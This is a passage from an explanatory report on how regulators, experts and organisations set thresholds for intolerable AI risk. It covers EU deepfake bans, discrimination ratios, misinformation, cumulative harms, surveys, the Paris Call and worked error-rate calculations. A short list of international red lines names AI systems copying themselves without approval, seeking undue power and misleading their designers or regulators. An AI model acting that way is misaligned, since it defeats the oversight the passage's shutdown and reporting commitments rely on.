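- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second condition makes this a rule about residual risk. The rule allows a general image generator that is technically able to make the forbidden pictures, as long as its safeguards reliably prevent this and the provider corrects misuse it learns about. A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system professionally, breaks the law only by setting out to make such material.

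The guidance also explains the limits of the ban on intimate images. The ban covers removing the swimsuit from someone's holiday photograph. It does not cover brightening an existing nude photograph, because this reveals nothing more, although publishing the result may break other laws. Cartoonish bodies, virtual fitting rooms that expose nothing intimate and medical simulations with the patient's consent are also outside the ban. Under the child abuse ban, police investigators and people testing a system's safeguards have a defence where national law provides one.

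In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support a ban on sexual deepfakes but want it to exempt legitimate uses. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, they point out that the images overwhelmingly depict women and have a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation. For example, if a local councillor resigns after strangers circulate fake pictures of her, she is harmed personally and her voters lose a representative.

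These bans are precise partly because the drafters had years of incidents to study. But anyone who had seen DeepNude in 2019 could already have described much of the same detail, including the victim, the missing consent and the kind of picture. A company that writes its own examples can draw on other companies' incidents instead of waiting for its own.

### A German scale and an American list

In October 2019, the German government's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body, proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could cause. It matched each level with a response.

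| Level | Potential for harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties and checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also measures such as approval before release |
| 4 | Serious | Also measures such as continuous supervision through a live connection to the regulator |
| 5 | Untenable | A full or partial ban |

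The scale gives a regulator several options short of a ban, and a system can move up or down as evidence accumulates. The EU's scheme also has grades below its prohibited practices: high-risk systems with strict duties, systems that need only transparency, and everything else. The two schemes differ mainly in how they define the top grade. "Untenable" is general wording, which critics also disliked in NIST's framework, and a reader has to judge how bad a harm is before knowing whether the ban applies. Article 5 names the practices, so it is easier to apply to a call centre, but it doesn't cover practices its drafters didn't think of. For example, seven years passed between DeepNude and the 2026 amendment.

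In the United States, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. As Raman and colleagues note, it told federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk". An accompanying framework listed uses that were off limits to agencies in their national security work. The list included:

- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
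- unlawfully disadvantaging someone because of, for example, race, sex, religion or disability
- inferring a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status
- removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

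The American list covers national security and defence uses, which the EU's AI Act exempts. Both lists address emotions and biometrics, even though the two governments approach regulation differently. Some of the American entries add less than they appear to. For example, the entry that bars agencies from "unlawfully" disadvantaging people mostly repeats existing law. The entry on immigration decisions adds more because it prohibits a use that might otherwise be legal.

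It is unclear how much force the list still has. The memorandum fulfilled a requirement of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but the list is safer to use as a model for writing prohibitions than as a guide to what US agencies may do in late 2026.

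### The Berkeley thresholds for persuasion, toxic content and discrimination

The laws and lists above cover how people use AI systems, while the UC Berkeley report by Raman and colleagues is mainly for developers of general-purpose models. Four of the report's eight categories concern harm to individuals, rights or society. For socioeconomic disruption, it gives the job-loss threshold, which is hard to apply because it lacks numbers and dates. The other three categories raise different problems.

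| Category | Berkeley threshold, in short | What a reader still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | AI-assisted methods outpace existing ones at extracting sensitive information or cloning identities for fraud | How large a lead counts, and over which year's methods |
| Persuasion and manipulation | False information in a model's output causes immediate severe harm, which faster spread can worsen | What counts as "immediate" and "severe" |
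| Toxic content | The model complies with requests for illegal content | How often it may fail to refuse |
| Toxic content | The model's output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or to human rights violations | How to establish the link |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds the industry's accepted standards and produces a substantial disparity | Which standard, and what to do if the whole industry is biased |

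Read literally, the first threshold for toxic content is the strictest in the table, because a single illegal image would cross it. No developer of a widely used image generator could promise to prevent every such image. If people make a million attempts in a month and the model refuses 99.9% of them, it still produces 1,000 images. The EU's 2026 amendment uses a better test, whether the safeguards are adequate and reliable, although "adequate" will need its own examples. Many people would find 1,000 images of child abuse a month intolerable whatever the refusal rate. A company could therefore set a maximum number of images as well as a minimum refusal rate, and treat any confirmed image as a reason to repair the safeguards at once.

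The second threshold for toxic content describes an outcome, so it can justify withdrawing a model but can't guide the decision to release one.

### Working through a discrimination ratio

Discrimination seems the easiest category to quantify. An auditor divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.7.

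Auditors often treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' approval rates as a warning. The figure comes from a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Raman and colleagues suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little significant disparity. However, whether a result falls within that range can depend on which group's rate is the numerator. A ratio of 0.82 is within the range, but dividing the same two rates the other way gives 1.22, which is outside it.

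At 0.7 the lender clearly has something to investigate. Whether it has found an intolerable harm depends on facts that the ratio leaves out.

The first is the number of applicants. The lender approved 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 21 of 50 from the other, and a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. If each group had 5,000 applicants and the gap in approval rates stayed the same, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

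If people in group B have more unpaid debt on average, part of the gap may also reflect their ability to repay, so the auditor should compare equally creditworthy applicants. That comparison can also reveal discrimination that the ratio doesn't show. The lender that refused 30% of one group and 20% of equally creditworthy people in another approved 70% and 80%, so its ratio of 0.875 would have passed the test.

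A ratio doesn't measure how many people lose out or what they lose. If a shop offers a discount to 1% of one group and 0.7% of another, the ratio is again 0.7, but only three more people in every thousand miss out on a discount. In the lender's case, 18 more people in every hundred don't get a loan, which may have been for a house.

Averages can also hide the people who fare worst. Raman and colleagues warn that the ratio is meaningful only if the auditor looks at combinations of characteristics. The approval rates below are for a lender with equal numbers of applicants in each of the four combinations.

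| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both groups together | 55% | 50% | |

The ratio between the two groups is 50 ÷ 55, or about 0.91. The ratio between women and men is the same, so the lender passes both tests. But women in group B get loans at only two-thirds the rate of women in group A.

An example of intolerable discrimination therefore needs more than a ratio. With invented figures, it could read:

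> A lending model approves equally creditworthy applicants from one group, or one combination of groups, at less than 80% of the rate of another. At least 5,000 people a year are denied a loan because of the gap, and the lender is still using the model three months after an audit reported the gap.

The figure of 5,000 comes from Raman and colleagues, who suggest calling a group "large-scale" above that size. With a gap of 18 percentage points, a lender would reach that figure with about 28,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group. The last condition separates a mistake from a decision to carry on. Discrimination law still applies to cases that fall short of the example.

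### Misinformation, where the setting decides

Raman and colleagues discuss misinformation at length, using the word for falsehoods that people share without meaning to deceive, as opposed to deliberate disinformation. A model can generate misinformation by inventing facts, telling users what they want to hear, or accepting a false claim in a question. In one study they cite, the language model GPT-3 agreed with between 4.8% and 26% of incorrect statements.

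They prefer to measure whether a model's confidence is justified rather than set thresholds for these tendencies themselves, because some invention may be unavoidable in a language model and is useful for writing fiction. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. A hospital could then send every answer below a chosen confidence level to a doctor. A known weakness of this method is that calibration measured on familiar questions may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

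The harm also depends on the setting. An error rate that would kill some house plants if the advice were about watering could kill people if the advice were medical. The researchers then consider how far and how fast a falsehood might spread, and point to the Breakout Scale, which runs from one community on one platform (category 1) to a falsehood that triggers a policy response (category 6). Their example of an intolerable case is misinformation about vaccines during a pandemic, which can harm the people who believe it, spread infection to others and prolong the economic damage.

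For health applications, they mention a common product standard of 95% reliability with 95% confidence. An evaluator could demonstrate this with 59 randomly chosen questions and no errors, because a system that was right only 95% of the time would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The test is easy to run, but the guarantee is weak. A service that only just met the standard and answered 10,000 health questions a day would give 500 wrong answers daily. Judging whether that is acceptable requires knowing how a typical wrong answer affects a patient.

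When a model is both uncertain and risky, Raman and colleagues recommend barring it from sensitive uses such as diagnosis or criminal sentencing. This is more practical than stopping the model altogether, because the same model may be harmless in a gardening app.

Their threshold still misses part of the problem they describe. It requires "immediate severe harms", but much of the case study is about a slow loss of trust in news and institutions, in which no single falsehood does severe damage. They ask whether it is already too late to set a threshold for misinformation, and suggest that people have grown more tolerant of it as social media became part of daily life. If so, people surveyed about how much misinformation they can accept will give more lenient answers each decade, even as the harm increases.

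### How small harms add up

An organisation normally compares its own risk with its own tolerance. This misses harms that are serious only in total, as when thousands of firms each cut a few jobs. Raman and colleagues think the most probable of the insidious risks from AI will come from the cumulative effect of systems in critical fields.

The lender with the ratio of 0.7 shows how this can happen even when no firm's figures change. In two hypothetical markets, applicants try five lenders, each with the same approval rates. The lenders in the first market use separate models whose errors are unrelated, while those in the second have all bought the same model, so anyone refused by one is refused by all.

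| | Refused by any one lender | Refused by all five, separate models | Refused by all five, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| Group B | 58% | 7% | 58% |

Most people in the first market eventually get a loan, but in the second, more than half of group B can't borrow from any lender. Real lenders' decisions are never completely unrelated, so an actual market would fall between the two. An auditor who examined each lender separately would find the same ratio of 0.7 in both markets. To detect the difference, someone would have to track applicants across lenders or find out how many lenders share a supplier.

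Harms can also be too small for any one victim to complain about. If a shopping chatbot tricks two million people into each spending €5 more than they intended, they lose €10 million in total. The Commission tells regulators to consider scale and cumulative effects when they assess manipulation, but it also says that the effect on individuals must always be significant. A loss of €5 probably isn't, so Article 5 wouldn't prohibit the scheme. Consumer protection law could still apply because it doesn't require significant harm.

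Rare but severe harms add up across companies in the same way. Suppose 20 companies each have 50 million users, and each accepts a risk that its chatbot will contribute to one suicide per million users a year. Each company would stay within its tolerance at 50 deaths a year, but together they would contribute to 1,000. A company might defend its own 50 as a small number among so many users, even though nobody decided that 1,000 was acceptable.

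Stricter tolerances would reduce the total number of deaths, but no company can use its own data alone to work out how strict to be. It would also need to know how many competitors it has and how much risk they accept, and the answer would change whenever a new one entered the market. Environmental regulators face a similar problem when several factories share a river, and they can set a limit for the river and divide it among the factories. Doing the same for chatbots would first require counting the deaths, which means collecting incident reports in a common form from every company.

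### Intolerable, or a matter for ordinary law?

Some people would keep most of these harms off a list of intolerable risks. Discrimination, fraud and child abuse were illegal long before AI, and courts have procedures for establishing the facts, hearing a defence and setting a proportionate penalty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside Article 5 may still be unlawful under other rules, such as the EU's data protection regulation, so a narrow list doesn't permit everything it leaves out. A long list could also make staff take "intolerable" less seriously.

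A harder objection is that stopping a system can make things worse. Suppose the lender's model has a ratio of 0.7 among equally creditworthy applicants, but the loan officers it replaced had a ratio of 0.6. Bringing the officers back would increase discrimination. The right response is to repair the model or replace it with something fairer, which a court or regulator can order. An absolute ban on misinformation would also leave a company to decide what is true on disputed questions and give it a strong incentive to suppress anything doubtful.

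Supporters of a broader list answer that ordinary law depends heavily on victims knowing what happened to them. A rejected applicant doesn't see the approval rates. A woman may learn about fake images of herself only after her colleagues have seen them, and a court can't make them forget the images. Lawsuits also come late. The Florida mother sued eight months after her son died, whereas an example in the company's own rules could have applied before the chatbot was released.

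The EU's treatment of sexual images shows that criminal law and the AI Act's ban can work together. The 2026 regulation still allows criminal prosecution, with a safeguard against punishing the same conduct twice. According to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*, EU lawmakers have also agreed to make it a crime to design, adapt or distribute AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material. Criminal law deals with people who intend the harm, while the ban also covers companies that didn't intend to produce such images but left out the safeguards.

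The best guide to where a practice belongs seems to be how much good it does when nobody abuses it. Making sexual images of children has no benefit outside police work and safety testing, so an absolute ban would give up almost nothing useful. Lending models and chatbots that answer health questions help people, and ordinary law is better suited to correcting their faults. They belong on the list of intolerable harms when the damage is large and the company knows about it but carries on, as in the lending example above. The case for including them is even stronger for a company that sells in 60 countries, because some of those countries will have no working law against the harm, and the company's own list may be the only limit there.

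## Who should decide what is intolerable

If a company's own list is the only limit on a harm, the company decides how much of that harm other people must live with. Other bodies could set the limit instead, or at least help set it.

| Who decides | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | It knows its system best and can act the same day | It gains from a lenient line, while outsiders bear much of the harm |
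| An industry body | Rivals that adopt one line can't undercut each other by lowering it | Its members pay for it, and may settle on a line that suits the least careful of them |
| A regulator or legislature | It answers to the public and can enforce the line | It often knows less than the companies, and laws change slowly |
| The people exposed | They know what the harm would cost them and have the best claim to refuse it | They are hard to gather, may disagree, and may lack technical knowledge |
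| An international agreement | It covers harms that cross borders, and companies can't escape it by moving | States agree slowly, often on vague wording, and any of them can decline to sign |

### Why companies should not decide alone

Raman and colleagues argue that industry cannot set tolerances by itself because tolerance for risk differs between sectors, institutions and countries. A rich country might withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere. An attack that costs $1 billion would take 0.05% of a $2 trillion economy's yearly output, but 10% of a $10 billion economy's. A system that works worse for one group may also cause much deeper resentment where institutions have mistreated that group before.

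This is a good argument against a single line for the whole world. It is a weaker argument against letting companies decide, because a company could set a different line for each country, and an international agreement on one figure would have the same problem. The conflict of interest the Future of Life Institute described, in which a company profits from a risk outsiders bear, is a better reason to involve other people.

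The companies' record so far doesn't support letting them decide what is intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' published frameworks and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. The frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors' instead of a fixed baseline.

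*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that a company sets its risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses, and that most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is. It argues that regulators should set tolerances through democratic processes, as they do in other high-risk industries. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are trying to set the tolerances for everyone without any democratic deliberation.

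### What regulators don't know, and how lines age

A regulator needs to understand what AI systems can do before it can sensibly decide which risks are intolerable. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise, and that governments and the public lack the tools to take part meaningfully. DemNext therefore wants more public deliberation, but a company could use the same facts to argue that it should decide for itself.

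Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Like California, the EU decides which models to regulate most closely by how much computing was used to train them, though its threshold is 10^25 operations rather than 10^26. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a public consultation in which 14 of 45 participants said that such figures can quickly become outdated. One reason is that developers keep learning to build capable models with less computing.

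Both objections concern tests and technology more than harm. Fifty deaths will be as bad in 2036 as in 2026, so a legislature could define intolerable harm in law and let a technical body revise the tests every few months. The engineers who estimate how many patients a hospital's ranking model will miss have no special authority to decide how many misses are acceptable.

Raman and colleagues suggest a similar division of work. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe slow, society-wide harms are, regulators would set the acceptable levels, and developers would have to show that their models stay below them. Governments would still need enough experts of their own to check the developers' evidence.

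A citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen at random to reflect the wider population, could also judge what levels of risk are acceptable. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society will bear. They work too slowly for emergencies, so the essay proposes that they set limits on emergency action in advance and that officials act quickly within those limits.

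Technical questions and questions about values partly overlap. When a developer "cannot rule out" that a model would help a terrorist, someone has to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous, and that decision depends on how much uncertainty people are willing to accept.

### What experts said in two surveys

Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts to a survey in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them answered the question about who should set thresholds.

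| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The score for AI companies alone was the lowest for any of the 98 statements. Experts were also very worried that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). They still wanted companies to contribute (1.12), slightly more than the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and clearly more than the general public (0.66). Some experts warned that affected people often lack the technical knowledge to give useful input.

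The makeup of the sample may have skewed the results towards shared decisions. Most invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, and only about a fifth of participants who gave their sector worked in private companies. The researchers also acknowledge that asking people how to set thresholds may imply that thresholds are desirable.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 303 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk and got 76 replies. One was for a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, to set red lines that would trigger an immediate halt if crossed. Depending on the kind of risk, 51% to 78% agreed that this would be effective. 97% thought it technically feasible.

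Raman and colleagues cite this result to support having third parties set thresholds, but it supports that only indirectly. The experts rated red lines, an outside body and an immediate halt as one package, and the survey didn't ask whether they would have preferred a different decision-maker. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it, which removes the main objection to regulators. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied.

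### How much risk the public would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians. Of these, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. To cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

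The comparison with flying is hard to interpret. Noetel gives the risk of death as one in 30 million per flight, while the forecasters he cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years has a total risk of about one in 100,000. A 2% chance of catastrophe is 2,000 times as high, but not everyone would die in it. The gap is very large on any reasonable calculation, but its size depends on what one compares.

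How much risk people will tolerate also depends on what "catastrophe" means. A person who refuses a 1% risk of human extinction might accept a 1% risk of an expensive cyberattack. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. Those odds look far higher than the Australians would tolerate, but MIT's definition of catastrophe includes financial losses of more than $100 billion.

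People's answers may also differ from their behaviour, since many who want airline-grade safety already use AI every day. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were evenly balanced (−0.02) on whether to base thresholds on the risks people seem to accept in everyday life. A good reason to be cautious about that method is that people can avoid the risk of driving by staying at home but cannot opt out of an epidemic.

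Most of the Australians in Noetel's survey said they wouldn't trade a good deal of safety for progress, and only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. These results are still useful to a company that assumes the public would make that trade.

### Common lines in late 2026

Scientists have found it easier than governments to agree on international red lines. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should:

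- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of these lines

The line on copying is the clearest because an investigator can check whether a person gave approval. The words "unduly" and "substantially" are as open to disagreement as NIST's wording.

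At the Seoul summit two months later, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in early 2025. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December.

The closest thing to a common position is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which leaders and companies signed on 9 November. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

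The signatories of the Paris Call promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But the declaration doesn't specify any level of risk or capability at which they must shut a model down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks teeth. That criticism seems fair with respect to limits, although comparable test results would make it easier to agree on limits later.

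Two weeks after the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if countries meet that deadline, organisations will have no global threshold for intolerable risk for most of 2027.

### Who would have to prove the danger

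In the United States, several proposals would let the federal government block a dangerous model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by 4 December. Members of both parties have shown interest, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced one bipartisan outline on 19 November.

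All three proposals in Transformer's article would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but with different powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have none to cite when it blocked a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which might narrow the gap between what the government knows and what the companies know.

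A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make blocking a model much harder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

The standard of proof can matter as much as the risk threshold. Suppose government testers think there is a 5% chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year. If the company needs approval before release, the regulator can withhold it until the company provides better evidence. If the government instead has to prove imminent danger in court, a judge could reasonably decide that a 5% chance over a year does not make the danger imminent, and the company could release the model. Requiring proof of imminence will therefore let some dangerous models through, but the approval requirement has the drawback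 of delaying some safe ones.

### What an organisation can do meanwhile

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to consult the public and seek regulators' guidance while no official tolerance exists. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a regional exercise in which 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 people.

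A hospital could manage with far fewer people. It might invite a dozen former emergency patients, some of them from groups whose urgency the ranking model could underrate, and several of the nurses who would check the model's rankings. They need a specific question, such as whether they would accept five missed patients a year, compared with 12 now, if three of the five came from one small group. The hospital would learn very little from a general question such as "Do you trust AI?"

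The hospital should ask before it signs the contract, while the answers can still change the decision. It should also let someone independent choose and brief the participants, because a panel that hears only from the supplier will probably approve the supplier's plan.

Consulting people about what is intolerable does not make them responsible for the decision. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but placed the main responsibility on developers and bodies such as governments and regulators. The study warns of an "accountability sink", where responsibility is shared so widely that nobody holds it. A named person at the hospital therefore still has to make the decision and answer for it.

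The organisation can then publish its line, the reasons for it, whom it consulted, and which of their requests it refused. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a developer should justify and document any significant departure from the tolerances other industries use. Each later version should list the changes and the reasons for them, as the Seoul signatories promised. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought that a company should disclose publicly when it exceeds a threshold (0.81). They also wanted a company that crosses a red line to tell its board (1.38) and an independent public body (1.35).

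People who disagree with a decision should write their objection in their own words, and it should reach the board unedited. Staff will do this only if it is safe. Between 66% and 75% of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey thought that protecting whistleblowers would effectively reduce risk, and governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for them. An objection is most useful when it includes a prediction that someone can check. The hospital's record might read:

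> The panel voted seven to two to accept five missed patients a year. The two who voted against expect nurses to check low rankings less carefully once they trust the model. If nurses are catching fewer than 40% of its errors in September, the panel will vote again.

The model ranks 20 seriously ill patients a year too low. If the hospital caught 40% of these errors, it would miss 12 of the patients, as many as nurses would miss without the model.

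## Turning examples into risk tolerances with numbers

The hospital's panel could vote on five missed patients a year because staff had already worked out the figure. Most examples of intolerable harm don't include one. To get a figure, an organisation grades the harm by severity, decides how often it could tolerate a harm of that grade, and traces how a system fault would cause it. It can then work backwards from that limit to a failure rate that testers can measure.

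Suppose the same hospital wants to offer patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. Its staff fear that the chatbot will tell someone with an urgent condition to wait, and that the delay will severely injure them.

### Grading the harm

NIST's 2012 guide to assessing information-security risk, SP 800-30, grades adverse effects on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". An effect that involves loss of life or a life-threatening injury is "high", and several such effects together are "very high". An untreated heart attack in one patient is therefore "high", while untreated heart attacks in two patients could be "very high", the same grade as an epidemic.

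A logarithmic scale, on which each grade is a fixed multiple of the one below, leaves more room for extreme harms. Raman and colleagues cite the harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which covers tangible harms, such as injury, and intangible ones, such as loss of privacy. The framework generally uses a logarithmic scale because damage from AI could escalate quickly. Raman and colleagues suggest that severity scales might run from 10 deaths to 10 million, or from $1 million of damage to many billions.

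Such a scale suits a developer whose model could contribute to an epidemic, but it is too coarse at the bottom for a hospital. A lowest band of 0–10 deaths would put a year with nine deaths beside a year with none. The hospital might write its own:

| Grade | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needless worry or a wasted journey |
| 2 | Delayed treatment, followed by full recovery |
| 3 | Severe injury, such as permanent disability |
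| 4 | One death |
| 5 | Several deaths or severe injuries from the same fault |

The kind of harm the hospital measures matters as much as the number of grades. Raman and colleagues note that people may accept quite different risks if they measure quality of life instead of lives lost. A scale based only on deaths would leave out a patient who could no longer speak after a stroke. The rest of the calculation uses grade 3.

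### How other industries chose a maximum frequency

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limits on the risks people already took. For workers, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. For members of the public, who don't choose the risk and aren't paid to take it, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable because it adds very little to everyday dangers. Koessler and colleagues report the same two figures for the public in the UK nuclear industry.

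Between those two public limits, an operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator buys a $50,000 filter that would prevent a severe injury every year, but can leave out a system that costs $5 million a year and would prevent one injury in a thousand years. Critics find the principle vague and think it can stifle innovation. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that Britain's nuclear regulator relies on ALARP more than on fixed numbers, and so has to judge each plant individually.

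US aviation has a stricter-looking figure. The chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains where the number comes from:

1. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
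3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 different faults that could bring it down.
4. If each gets an equal share of the total, the limit for one fault is one per billion hours.

The figure therefore applies to a single kind of fault, and applying it to a whole AI system would be about 100 times stricter than aviation's standard. Koessler and colleagues give a similar example from US rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

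According to Behrens and Özcan, a US nuclear operator must show that damage to the reactor core is less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a large release of radioactivity, which is a later stage of an accident, less likely than one in a million. They describe these as requirements, but Koessler and colleagues quote the US regulator as treating its safety goals as a guide for writing general rules. At the core-damage limit, the country's roughly 95 reactors would together average about one damaged core a century.

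These figures are based on a comparison with the risks of ordinary life. In 1986 the US regulator decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. Core damage is a convenient stand-in for that risk because it comes before any injury, and engineers can estimate it without predicting the wind or the speed of an evacuation. But it can overstate the danger, as in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which badly damaged a core but released little radioactivity.

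Many regulators use one in a million a year as the acceptable risk of death for an individual, but they agree much less about disasters with many victims. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. Koessler and colleagues think most regulators reviewed and copied figures from elsewhere, and that few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. The widespread use of one in a million is therefore weaker evidence for that figure than it looks. Koessler and colleagues add that AI's benefits may not resemble any other industry's, in which case copying another industry's figures would not be enough.

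### Choosing the hospital's figure

The hospital can still use the British figures as a starting point. If 500,000 patients use the assistant each year, a one-in-a-million annual risk for each patient comes to 0.5 patients a year. HSE's figure is for deaths, so applying it to severe injuries is cautious. The staff then list five ways the assistant could severely injure someone, including missed emergencies and wrong doses, and give each an equal share of the 0.5. The tolerance for missed emergencies is then 0.1 severe injuries a year, or one every ten years.

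A tolerance also needs a time period, a geographic scope and a rule about which causes of harm count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A frontier developer may have to count harm anywhere in the world, whereas the hospital can count only harm to its own patients. The hospital also has to decide whether to count harm to a patient who ignored good advice.

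The same average of 0.1 a year could mean one injured patient every ten years, or a faulty update that injures 50 patients in a week once every 500 years. Many regulators set separate limits for the death of one person and the death of many in one event. The hospital's grade 5 would need its own, stricter frequency limit for the same reason.

### Working back to an error rate

The assistant will have 2 million conversations a year. Staff estimate that 5% will concern something urgent, and that only one in ten wrong answers in urgent cases will lead to severe injury, because many patients given bad advice will get worse and call an ambulance anyway.

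| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent conversations a year | 2,000,000 × 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answers to them, at an error rate of *p* | 100,000 × *p* | 100,000*p* |
| Severe injuries a year | 100,000*p* × 0.1 | 10,000*p* |
| Error rate at the tolerance | 0.1 ÷ 10,000 | 0.00001 |

The assistant may therefore give one wrong answer in 100,000 urgent cases, which is about one a year.

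To check this, testers give the assistant urgent cases and have doctors judge its answers. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers want that chance to be at most 5% when *p* is 1 in 100,000, so that an assistant with an error rate at or above that limit would very probably have made a mistake. This requires *n* to be about 3 ÷ *p*, or about 300,000 tests without a failure.

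| Tests without a failure | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Injuries a year ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 | More than 100 |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 10 |
| 30,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 1 |
| 300,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 0.1 |

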